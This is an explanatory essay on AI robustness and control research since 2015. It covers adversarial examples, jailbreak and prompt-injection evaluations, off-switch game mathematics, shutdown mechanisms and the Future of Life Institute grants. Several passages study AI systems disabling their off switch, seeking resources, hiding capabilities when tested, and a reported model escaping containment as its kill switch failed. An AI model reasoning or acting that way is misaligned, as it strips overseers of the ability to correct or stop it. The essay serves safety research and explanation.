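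The formula also explains why random noise has so little effect. If each input goes up or down by 1/255 at random, the effects mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and if all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is ε · m · √n, or about 0.015. The deliberate change produces a shift 388 times as large.

For a linear model, this is simple arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and changes of this kind raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The changes were much larger than 1/255, but people could still read the digits. They argued that deep networks share the weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts, such as ReLUs, to make them easier to train. As evidence, they showed that changes calculated as if a deep network were linear could fool it. One network got 89.4 per cent of the altered digits wrong, with an average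 confidence of 97.6 per cent.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this explanation "currently generally accepted" and proposed a different one. A network of ReLUs consists of many linear pieces joined at their edges, and the explanation assumes that a photograph and its altered copy lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that they don't, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. This refutes the assumption as stated, but the arithmetic for linear models still holds, and a network's output can still rise steadily along a path that crosses many pieces. The number of inputs is probably part of the reason deep networks are vulnerable, but not all of it.

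Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a defence, *adversarial training*, which adds freshly altered examples to the training data. It reduced the network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, though the network was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes. Training with random noise instead left the error rate between 86 and 90 per cent.

### With and without an attacker

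Adversarial examples make it hard to keep security apart from validity, because the weakness is in the model before any attacker appears.

The pedestrian detector shows why. Suppose all its weights have a size of 0.01, and 51 per cent of them are positive and 49 per cent negative. The weights then add up to about 30. If every input falls by a tenth of its range on a dull afternoon, the score falls by 3, about half as much as in the attack. Nobody intended this drop, but it has the same cause as the attack, which is that the effects of a very large number of small weights can add up. Unlike random noise, light, fog and a new camera change many pixels in a coordinated way. An engineer investigating the drop would call it a distribution shift and treat it as a validity problem.

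Goodfellow and colleagues' own interpretation of their results fits validity better than security. They concluded that the models were not learning the "true underlying concepts" behind the labels. They compared the models to a Potemkin village, a convincing front, because the models worked on ordinary images but failed on improbable ones. Russell and colleagues had put the study of learned concepts under long-term validity.

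*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that when a running model behaves strangely, its defenders often can't tell whether it has encountered something new or is under attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives reasons to study adversarial examples even where nobody will attack. One is that they reveal a large gap between machines and people that ordinary accuracy scores don't show.

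The attacker still makes a difference to the risk. If one in a billion of the possible small changes to a photograph would fool the model, chance will almost never produce one, but an attacker who can calculate the right change will succeed every time. Engineers can therefore use average performance to test how a model handles weather, but have to consider the worst case when they test it against attackers. Both problems may well need the same repair. Programmers fixed Heartbleed by correcting a few lines of code, but nobody can fix the detector that way because no single weight is wrong.

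### Where robustness stands

More than a decade later, the original problem of making models robust to small changes in images remains largely unsolved. The accuracy that verification tools can guarantee against such changes is still well below ordinary accuracy. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call image robustness a "toy" problem on which progress has been slow, and argue that the field has since moved on to language models, where the problems are harder. In a *jailbreak*, a user words a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone places instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read while working.

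Prompt injection resembles the Bash bug, since in both cases software treats text from a stranger as a command. Programmers could fix Bash by separating text from commands, but a language model receives its instructions and the text it reads in the same form. Reputation scores like those suggested in 2015 don't help much, because a reliable website may carry comments from anyone.

Rando and colleagues compare this with work on images, in which researchers agreed on what an attacker could do (change each pixel by at most 8/255, say) and what counted as success (a wrong label). They have no such agreement on either for language models. An attacker can write anything, and "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers. The judge makes mistakes, and attackers can fool it too. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge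 may score nearly perfectly and still miss whatever the judge misses.

Finding the worst-case attack has also become harder. Programs can calculate the most damaging change to an image better than people can, but people still find stronger attacks with text, so defenders lack an automatic supply of difficult training examples. Companies also update their models without notice, so one team often can't repeat another's test.

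Rando and colleagues consider three objections to their own argument. The first is that the field looks less successful only because it has turned from toy problems to real ones. The second is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because a model only has to avoid certain answers, whatever the context. They respond that a user can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. The third is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that the worst case has barely improved.

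Evidence from 2026 supports part of each position. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This shows how widespread the weakness is, but not how many attempts failed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), whose steering committee included Russell and Tegmark, reports that people can consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical knowledge.

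Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured how much effort it takes to jailbreak leading models. In July 2026 they tested four models on requests about weapons and cyberattacks, looking for jailbreaks that worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one area. An automated search found 63 for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. Neither the search nor experts found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues estimated that the cost differed more than a hundredfold between the weakest and strongest models, though for the two strongest they could estimate only a minimum.

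This is hard to reconcile with the title of Rando and colleagues' paper, which says that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress". Some companies have made common attacks much more expensive, largely by adding several layers of checks, and Timm and colleagues say that the others could do the same with published methods. But Timm and colleagues' tests left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which are a more demanding test, and they warn that a model without failures is not necessarily secure. A determined attacker can also choose the weakest model. Newer models do not always do better, either. Grok 4.5 resisted the biological jailbreaks that had worked on its predecessor, but the automated search found more jailbreaks for it overall.

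Developers can now make attacks harder, but they can't show that no attack exists. That may be enough for a chatbot that occasionally gives a rude answer, but it falls far short of the guaranteed benefits in the 2015 definition of robustness.

### Three expectations from 2015

Russell and colleagues thought it "probable" that AI would be used in cyberattacks, and it has been. Bengio and colleagues report a steep rise in misuse, with cyberattacks among the main examples. They also report that new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent, which helps defenders only if they can repair the vulnerabilities in time.

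Attackers can often bypass a cipher instead of breaking it, as Heartbleed showed, so the view that cryptography favours defenders is of limited help here. Bengio and colleagues describe getting defence ahead of offence as a central challenge and call for AI tools that favour defenders.

Attacks from "within" have become a practical concern. Bengio and colleagues report that AI behaviour that undermines human control is now a major challenge in safety testing, and they treat it as an early warning of worse problems. They worry that a model may recognise a test and hide what it can do, much like the survey's system that behaves well until people release it.

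## Control: keeping the ability to correct or stop a system

The fourth heading in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* concerns what people can do when a running system goes wrong.

### In the loop and on the loop

Russell and colleagues thought it might be desirable to keep "some form of meaningful human control" over certain safety-critical systems, especially vehicles and weapons. They mention having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop" but define neither term. In common usage, a person in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it, while a person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene.

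The difference between having a person in the loop and on the loop matters most when the person does nothing. Suppose a ship's defence system detects an approaching object while the officer on duty is distracted. If the officer is in the loop, the system waits for approval, and a missile may hit the ship. If the officer is on the loop, the system fires unless the officer stops it, and it may shoot down an airliner.

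Neither arrangement guarantees that the control is meaningful. An officer who has to approve 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each, and will probably accept whatever the system suggests. The 2015 document lists the definition of "meaningful human control" over weapons among its open questions in law and ethics, so its technical definition of control relies on a term it leaves unsettled. Even if engineers prove that a button works, the officer's ability to judge when to press it depends on the display, the training and the workload.

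### Handing a car back to its driver

Russell and colleagues called automated vehicles a "test-bed" for ways of granting control, and asked for research on the transition between automated navigation and a human driver. The main difficulty is that drivers need time to take over. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), a car covers 150 metres while its driver takes five seconds to put down a phone and look at the road. If the car recognises roadworks only when they are 120 metres ahead, the driver will take over too late. The automatic brakes described earlier, which respond in 0.2 seconds, could stop the car in about 70 metres.

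The design must work for slow drivers as well as typical ones. If one driver in a hundred needed 20 seconds to take over, the car would have to give 600 metres' notice to allow everyone enough time, or be able to stop safely when nobody responds. Reaction time is also an incomplete measure, because a driver with both hands on the wheel may not yet have noticed a motorcycle in the next lane. People who rarely drive also get less practice, which is a problem if the car returns control mainly in difficult situations.

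### Where a person's judgement is worth most

The document also includes the broader question of how to divide work between people and computers so that human judgement goes to the "highest-value decisions". Suppose a bank's payment program has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about a $5 refund and a 1 per cent chance of being wrong about a $10,000 transfer. A reviewer who corrects every mistake saves $2 on average by checking the refund and $100 by checking the transfer. When choosing which cases to send her, the bank should therefore consider how much a mistake would cost and how reliably she would catch it, not just how likely the mistake is.

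One project in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* was based on the expectation that this kind of control would become "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI improved. The proposed alternative was a system that acts as its operator would have acted if she had been involved. This would require less of her attention, but a wrong prediction of her decision could do harm. She would also need help to oversee work too complex for her to reason about alone.

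### Why a system might avoid being stopped

In the long-term part of their paper, Russell and colleagues consider systems that might have a reason to keep control, unlike a car that returns control to its driver. They argue that if a system selects the actions that best complete its task, avoiding anything that would stop it is "a natural subgoal".

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that an AI system would resist being switched off even without an instinct for self-preservation, because being switched off would prevent it from achieving its goal. Russell, who co-wrote the paper, had made the same point by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The paper uses the argument to answer some critics who had said that a system would resist only if someone programmed it to preserve itself.

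Suppose a system earns 10 points for finishing a task, has a 20 per cent chance of being switched off first, and would lose 1 point for the time it takes to disable the switch. Its expected score is 8 points if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables it. Its designers may never have thought about the switch when they set the reward. They could protect the switch so well that the system would lose more than 2 points by disabling it, but a more capable system might find an easier way.

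Russell and colleagues describe the acquisition of resources as another natural subgoal, since information, safety from disruption and freedom of action help with many tasks. One remedy they suggest studying is to make later rewards count for much less. Suppose a system earns 1 point per step, but could spend ten steps earning nothing in order to acquire computers that double its income from then on. If γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay, the plan pays only if

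2γ¹⁰ > 1

which means that γ must be above about 0.93. A system with a γ of 0.99 would acquire the computers, while one with a γ of 0.9 would keep working. But a low γ also makes a system neglect any harm that its actions cause later, and it doesn't discourage acquisitions that pay off quickly. The document also suggests goals of limited scope and experiments on simple systems that show these subgoals.

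Russell and colleagues call systems *corrigible* if they don't try to avoid being shut down, repurposed or altered, and they thought research on such systems looked "tractable". Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that people can alter a system while it is switched off, so stopping a system and correcting it are closely linked.

### Making a system indifferent

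Rewarding a system for being switched off can stop it from resisting, but only if it earns exactly as much as it would for finishing its task. If finishing the task is worth 10 points and being switched off is worth less, the system has a reason to disable the switch. If being switched off is worth 15, the system has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by frightening its owner.

Nate Soares and colleagues studied this "shutdown problem" in 2015 and, according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, found that a robot could at best be made indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. This safety is fragile because a robot with no reason to disable the switch also has no reason to maintain it, so it may let the switch fail if repairs would take any effort.

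Wängberg and colleagues list two other approaches besides indifference and the uncertainty discussed below. Designers could prevent a system from ever learning that people can switch it off, or make it prefer being off, so that it shuts itself down as soon as it can do damage. The first approach seems hard to maintain in a system that learns about the world, and a system built the second way may stop working just when it becomes useful.

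Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong applied the idea of indifference to reinforcement learning in their 2016 paper on safely interruptible agents. Imagine a warehouse robot that can enter aisle A to collect a parcel worth 10 points or aisle B to collect one worth 6. On half of its visits to aisle A, staff make it leave with nothing. Two standard learning methods estimate the value of entering an aisle differently:

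- Q-learning: reward now + γ · (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: reward now + γ · (value of the next action actually taken)

With γ set to 1 for simplicity, Q-learning assigns aisle A a value of 10, because the best next action is to collect the parcel, however often the staff prevent it. Sarsa averages the 10s and the 0s to get 5, so the robot learns to avoid the aisle where people stop it and switches to aisle B. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

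However, the robot learns nothing from being stopped. If staff stop it because people walk through aisle A, it will keep going back there. The proof covers only habits that a robot picks up from past interruptions. A system that plans ahead and understands its own switch could still calculate that disabling the switch would serve its goals.

### The off-switch game

Another line of work treats the interruption as information. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a robot play a game on the same side. Both receive the reward

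R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the person values. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possibility. It therefore has a reason to watch the person and ask questions. The person has a reason to teach, for example by demonstrating a task slowly instead of finishing it as fast as possible.

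The off-switch game reduces this to a single decision. The robot is considering an action that it believes has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. It can act without giving her a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it proceed or switches it off. She knows what the action is worth to her, so she allows it only if it is good:

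- Act: 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · (−20) = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait: 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the other two choices if the person decides rationally, and that it is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The proof depends on the link between her decision and the value of the action. If the robot treated being switched off as a random event, waiting would be worth −2 times the chance that it was not switched off. That is never more than 0, so the robot would do at least as well by switching itself off.

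### When the person errs or the robot is sure

People make mistakes, and sometimes a machine should not defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. Wängberg and colleagues derived the value of waiting for any pattern of human error. In the simplest case, the person makes the wrong choice with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Let G be the expected gain from the cases in which the action is good (6 in the example) and L the expected loss from the cases in which it is bad (8). Waiting is then worth

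(1 − q) · G − q · L

and it is the best choice as long as q is less than the smaller of G and L divided by their sum. In the example this limit is 6/14, or 43 per cent, so the robot should defer even to someone who is wrong two times in five. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes surer that its action is good.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate above which the robot should not wait |
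|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain about what a person values gains nothing by waiting for that person's decision, and it loses something if the person might make any mistake. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, tested several models of imperfect human decisions and also concluded that a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person values.

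Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a milder model of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With a β of 10, she wrongly stops the good action 27 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 12 per cent of the time. If the robot puts the chance that the action is good at 60 per cent, it should still wait for her decision, which is worth 3.4 points on average. At 95 per cent, waiting is worth 6.8 points and acting is worth 8.5, so the robot would bypass her.

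If the robot's confidence is justified, she should want it to bypass her, as in the case of the toddler. But the robot calculates from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. A robot that is 99 per cent sure for bad reasons will bypass a person who errs one time in twenty, even when she would have been right to stop it. Learning about her preferences doesn't remove the danger, because the robot's incentive to wait for her shrinks towards zero as its uncertainty does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot which knew her values perfectly might still need an off switch, since she could know some fact about the world that it lacks, but the switch helps only if the robot allows for that possibility.

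A robot can also be too uncertain, because one that asks about everything is of little use. In the table's third row, even a perfect answer adds only 0.2 points, so a question isn't worth asking if the person values the time it takes at more than 0.2 points.

### One concept or two?

The 2015 document appears to use "control" for different things in its short-term and long-term halves. The designer of a handover system worries about whether the driver can take over, and assumes the car will give up control. The long-term half is concerned that the system won't give up control, in which case even the best-designed button is useless if the system disables it. Russell and colleagues' slogan for control, "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?", suits the long-term problem better, because a car that returns control at a motorway exit is working as its engineers intended.

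The off-switch game connects interface design with corrigibility. The error rate q is largely what interface designers try to reduce. A driver who wakes up with two seconds to decide will make many more mistakes than one who has 20 seconds and a clear display, and the fewer mistakes she makes, the stronger the case for the car to defer to her. Better interfaces therefore make corrigible behaviour more likely in a system built on this model. The gain from waiting is the same kind of quantity as the value of sending a payment to the bank's reviewer.

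For a system with a fixed goal, better interfaces increase the incentive to disable the off switch. In the earlier example, the system had a 20 per cent chance of being switched off and gained 1 point by disabling the switch. If a better display helps people notice problems and raises that chance to 50 per cent, the system gains 4 points by disabling it. Because work on interface design can make the incentive problem worse, it seems best to treat the two as separate problems that people have to solve together if they want to decide whether a system keeps running.

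### Stopping a model in practice

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes procedures under which a halt order can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. This was OpenAI's main method of stopping its research models at the time, and it did not rely on the models' incentives. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports OpenAI's view that alignment alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm during research.

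OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that carries out these orders. A model produces output only when an inference engine, the software that runs the trained network, processes a request. According to *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a monitoring system stops a job by sending its identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the inference engine checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a temporary store of permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the engine refuses requests by default, much as a system with a person in the loop does nothing until someone approves. Control Room covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's frontier models, while the company's public services have separate shutdown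 procedures.

日本時事新聞 adds that the stop works whether or not researchers have built a stop function into their own programs, because the inference engine enforces it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) describes an earlier failure, during a training run in September 2026. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand.

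If the shutdown had worked in 35 seconds, most of the delay would have come from noticing and confirming the problem. Stopping a system also can't undo what it has already done. An agent that takes one action a second could take more than a thousand in those first 18 minutes, and another 35 after the order to stop.

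## What the 2015 grant programme funded

Within weeks of the Puerto Rico conference, the Future of Life Institute invited researchers to apply for a share of the $10 million that Elon Musk had promised. Its call for proposals listed verification, validity, security and control as example topics, with definitions copied from the priorities document.

### The call

A project was eligible if it aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial, even if its topic was not on the list, which the Future of Life Institute called "very incomplete". The institute expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 20 per cent on policy, 15 per cent on education, and 15 per cent on law, ethics and economics. It gave priority to research that would keep AI robust and beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". Work on near-term problems could also qualify if the solutions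 were likely to be first steps towards long-term solutions.

The Future of Life Institute wanted to fund research that would otherwise not happen. It told applicants that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), DARPA or a company's research budget. In *An International Request for Proposals*, a page of answers for applicants, it refused to fund existing research recast to fit the call. DARPA had paid for two of the examples in the priorities document, the verified quadcopter and the SAFE computer, so a proposal for more work of that kind would have been on topic but probably better suited to another funder.

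### From 300 applications to 37 grants

At the end of March, Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that the institute had received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. Expert reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners, about one in eight of all applicants and about half of those who reached the second round.

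The Open Philanthropy Project added $1,186,000 because it thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Musk had capped his contribution to this round at $6 million and required the institute to spend it evenly over three years. Projects lasting only one or two years would have left some of his money unspent, so the second donation also made short projects easier to fund. About eight of the 37 projects had ranked too low to win a grant before Open Philanthropy contributed.

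The Future of Life Institute put the total at about $7 million when it announced the awards and at $7.1 million in its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), but the award list in that report adds up to $6,704,830. The two higher figures probably describe the money available, since the two donations add up to $7,186,000. The listed awards were $4,756,023 for 32 research projects, $1,500,000 for a policy centre led by Nick Bostrom at Oxford, and $448,807 for four conference and teaching projects.

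A later Future of Life Institute page gives a total of $6.5 million. This lower figure may be what the researchers actually received, because the award list shows what reviewers recommended, while the institute paid multi-year grants one year at a time and could reduce or end them if progress was poor. Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, attributed the whole $7 million to Musk, which leaves out Open Philanthropy's share.

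### The technical projects by heading

Eight of the 32 research projects dealt with law, economics, research ethics, weapons policy, or forecasts and priorities for AI. The other 24 were technical and received $4,006,883, or 60 per cent of the recommended money. The institute had planned to give half to computer science.

The table puts each of these 24 projects under the heading whose definition in the call best matches the main result promised in the project's summary. Validity has two rows, one for projects about false assumptions and one for projects about what the system should do or what goals it should have.

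| Heading | Lead investigators, with sums in thousands of dollars | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ermon 250, Platzer 200, Aiken 101, Kumar 37 | $587,563 | 15% |
| Validity (assumptions) | Liang 255, Dietterich 200, Ziebart 134, Li 122 | $711,049 | 18% |
| Validity (requirements and values) | Russell 343, Rossi 275, Evans 227, Conitzer 200, Weld 200, Ouyang 100, Sotala 20 | $1,364,689 | 34% |
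| Security | Rubinstein 99 | $98,532 | 2% |
| Control | Fallenstein 250, Veloso 200, Christiano 50 | $500,000 | 12% |
| None of the four | Parkes 200, Wellman 200, Steunebrink 197, Herd 98, Weller 50 | $745,050 | 19% |

Just over half of the technical money went to validity, and security received almost nothing. Some of the classifications are debatable. In the largest project, Stuart Russell planned to extend inverse reinforcement learning into a game between a person and a machine. It is classed under validity because he aimed to align the machine's values with people's, but the work also led to the off-switch game, so it could be classed under control instead. Moving it would raise control's share to 21 per cent and lower validity's to 43 per cent. Fuxin Li's project was partly motivated by adversarial examples, and counting it as security would raise security's share to between 5 and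 6 per cent. Validity would still be the largest heading after either change.

Five projects fit none of the four headings, for two different reasons. David Parkes, Michael Wellman and Adrian Weller studied groups of AI systems, while each heading concerns a single system. Wellman, for example, planned to simulate trading programs to find out when they could destabilise a financial market. Such a market could crash even if every program in it met its own requirements, stayed under its owner's control and resisted intruders.

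Seth Herd and Bas Steunebrink worked on systems whose goals or constraints might change as they learn. The priorities document discusses self-modifying systems under long-term verification, but the call defines verification as proof, and Steunebrink proposed his project as an alternative to proof. He argued in his abstract that proofs depend on idealised assumptions and that Löb's theorem would make a self-modifying system lose trust in its successors. He wanted to test small, reversible changes against experience instead. The same reviewers gave Ramana Kumar $36,750 to build software for studying possible ways around Löb's theorem. Funding both projects was reasonable because nobody knew then which approach would work.

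### Training for the worst case

Percy Liang's project at Stanford tackled distribution shift in two ways. First, he wanted to train models that would work under a range of conditions. Ordinary training minimises the average error on data from one source. In *minimax* learning, the designer names a family F of possible sources and looks for the parameters θ that make the largest average error in the family as small as possible:

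minimise over θ the maximum over P in F of the average error of f(x; θ) on cases from P

Suppose a company has two pedestrian detectors. Model A is wrong in 2 per cent of cases by day and 30 per cent at night, while model B is wrong in 8 per cent by day and 12 per cent at night. Only a tenth of the training data comes from night driving, but the company expects that customers may do up to 60 per cent of their driving at night.

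| Share of cases at night | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (as in training) | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| 25% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 60% | 18.8% | 10.4% |

Ordinary training selects A because its average error on the training mix is lower. The minimax method selects B because its worst-case error is 10.4 per cent, compared with 18.8 per cent for A. The drawback is that customers who drive mostly by day will get a detector that makes nearly twice as many mistakes as A.

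The result also depends on which sources the family includes. If customers never did more than 20 per cent of their driving at night, the worst cases would be 7.6 per cent for A and 8.8 per cent for B, and the company should choose A. Someone still has to decide which conditions to allow for, as with the environmental assumption φ in a proof. A family that included every possible source would be useless, because for any model it would contain a source made up entirely of cases the model gets wrong.

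Liang's second idea, for conditions outside the family, was that the system would test its own assumptions while running and switch to a safe fallback if they failed. This is difficult because a car on the road has nobody to tell it the right answers. In 2016, Liang and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in his group, published a way to estimate a model's error without those answers.

A simplified version uses three detectors that look at different kinds of evidence, such as shape, movement and heat. Assume that they make their mistakes independently, and that each is right more than half the time and equally accurate whether or not a pedestrian is present. If p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies of two detectors, the share of cases on which they agree satisfies

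2 · agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) · (2p₂ − 1)

Suppose the first and second detectors agree on 86 per cent of cases, the first and third on 81.5 per cent, and the second and third on 78 per cent. The left side of the equation is then 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 for the three pairs. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.81, so the first detector is right 95 per cent of the time. If this estimate later dropped to 80 per cent, the car could slow down or ask the driver to take over.

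The method assumes that the three detectors make errors independently. This is a weaker assumption than that the new data resemble the old, but it can still be false. If heavy snow makes all three detectors miss the same pedestrians, they will agree with one another and the estimate will be too high.

### Saying "I don't know"

Brian Ziebart, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, began by observing that statistical models are often most confident where they have the least evidence. Suppose a bank's model predicts whether a customer will repay a loan. It divides the customer's income by $25,000 to get a score, then converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The bank has only lent to people earning up to $50,000, so it has no data on whether higher earners repay. The model gives an 88 per cent chance of repayment for someone earning $50,000, and 99.8 per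 cent for an applicant earning $150,000.

Ziebart considered the worst case "that still matches with previous experiences". He treated prediction as a game against an opponent who chooses the true answers but must keep them consistent with the statistics of the training data. The opponent has little freedom where data is plentiful, so the model can make confident predictions there. With almost no data, the opponent can choose nearly anything, and the safest prediction for a yes-or-no question is close to 50 per cent.

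This approach deals with *covariate shift*, in which the mix of cases changes but the relationship between a case and its answer stays the same. Anqi Liu and Ziebart had published a version for classification in 2014. In that version, the model multiplies its score for a case by how common such cases were in training, divided by how common they are in use. If high earners were a tenth as common in training as among the new applicants, the score of 6 would shrink to 0.6 and the probability to 65 per cent. The bank might then ask an employee to look at the application. But if a recession changes how likely people are to repay at a given income, the method's main assumption is false.

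Thomas Dietterich, at Oregon State University, wanted systems to recognise situations their designers had not thought of. He called these "unknown unknowns" in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Earlier AI research had dealt with "known unknowns", where a system has a list of possibilities but it is uncertain which is true. For example, a robot that assigns a 70 per cent probability to an animal being a dog and 30 per cent to its being a cat has no probability left for a fox.

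Dietterich's team planned to build on *conformal prediction*, which compares a new case with earlier ones. Suppose a system has 99 photographs of dogs, each scored for how unusual it looks, and a photograph of a new animal scores higher than all of them. A photograph of a dog from the same source would do this only one time in 100, so the system rejects the label "dog". If it rejects every label it has, the photograph probably shows something new, and the system can refer it to a person.

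Conformal prediction's usual guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as earlier ones. The team hoped to use better anomaly detectors to make the method safe with new kinds of object and arbitrary changes in the input. Dietterich proposed that systems that plan their actions should first avoid unsafe outcomes and only then pursue their goal.

False alarms limit how cautious such a system can be. At a threshold of one in 100, a car that checks ten objects a second could raise a false alarm every ten seconds. Its designers could make the threshold stricter, but the car would then miss more new objects.

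### Certificates for reasoning and motion

Stefano Ermon's project, also at Stanford, dealt with errors a system can make in its reasoning even when its model of the world is correct. Suppose a car's model contains 30 yes-or-no uncertainties, such as whether a certain pedestrian will cross. These can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about a billion. Calculating the probability of a collision requires finding how many of these combinations lead to one. Exact methods become too slow as the number of uncertainties grows. The usual approximations are faster, but most don't guarantee accuracy.

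Several of the papers from Ermon's group use random parity rules to get a fast estimate with a guarantee. For each rule, the program picks a random set of the uncertainties and keeps only the combinations in which an even number of them are true. On average, each rule removes half of the combinations. If a search program usually finds a collision among the remaining combinations after 20 rules but not after 21 or more, about 2²⁰, or a million, combinations must lead to a collision. If all combinations are equally likely, the probability of a collision is about one in a thousand. By repeating this with new random rules, the program can show that its estimate is very probably within a fixed factor of the true number. The guarantee covers only the calculation, so the estimate may not match the real risk if the model left something out, such as a cyclist.

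André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University worked on *hybrid systems*, in which a computer makes decisions in steps while a car or aircraft moves continuously. He had developed a proof tool, KeYmaera, and used it to analyse ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. That analysis took considerable effort, and the grant funded work to make such proofs easier for systems that contain AI.

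The automatic braking system described earlier shows how a proof can cover continuous motion. Leaving aside the response time, a car with speed v and deceleration k can stop before it reaches an obstacle at distance d if

d ≥ v²/2k

While the car brakes, d shrinks at the rate v. The right-hand side does too, because v falls at the rate k. So if the inequality is true when braking begins, it stays true until the car stops, and nobody has to simulate the journey. When the car isn't braking, the program only has to check that the inequality will still hold at its next opportunity to brake.

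A learned system can control the speed the rest of the time, as long as this simple program, like the HACMS monitor, can overrule it. Platzer's summary similarly states that a good design should not compromise safety when its performance degrades. As in the earlier example, the guarantee fails if the car has the wrong value for d or k.

### Two grants beyond the document, and few on deep learning

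Two of the grants dealt with attacks on learned models, which the priorities document did not mention. Benjamin Rubinstein, at the University of Melbourne, received $98,532 to build software for testing how well learning systems resist evasion, in which an attacker alters an input, and poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data. He treated both as optimisation problems. The software would calculate how small changes affect the result, make the most damaging change, bring it back within the limits set for the attacker, and repeat. Programs can calculate these effects automatically from a model's code, so the same tool could test many kinds of model.

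Li, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, received $121,642 for "Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong". His summary cites recent findings that imperceptible changes to pixels can fool deep networks, but most of the project was about knowing when to trust a network. Li proposed to measure how far a new image lies from the region where the network works well, so that a robot could avoid dangerous manoeuvres based on a doubtful prediction. Applicants and reviewers had corrected the document's omission within six months, though with only 3 per cent of the recommended money.

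Open Philanthropy said that deep learning and other cutting-edge topics were "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. For deep learning, that is an understatement. Only two of the 37 project summaries mention it, Li's and Kaj Sotala's. Sotala received $20,000 to study whether machines could learn moral concepts as people do. Together the two projects received 2 per cent of the money. But the programme's relevance to deep learning went beyond these two projects, because the methods of Liang, Ziebart and Dietterich address problems that deep networks share with other learned models.

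Open Philanthropy suspected that the application process was part of the reason. Applicants had to write long proposals for modest sums, and the institute told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some applicants from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds despite strong proposals, but Open Philanthropy did not get to ask them why.

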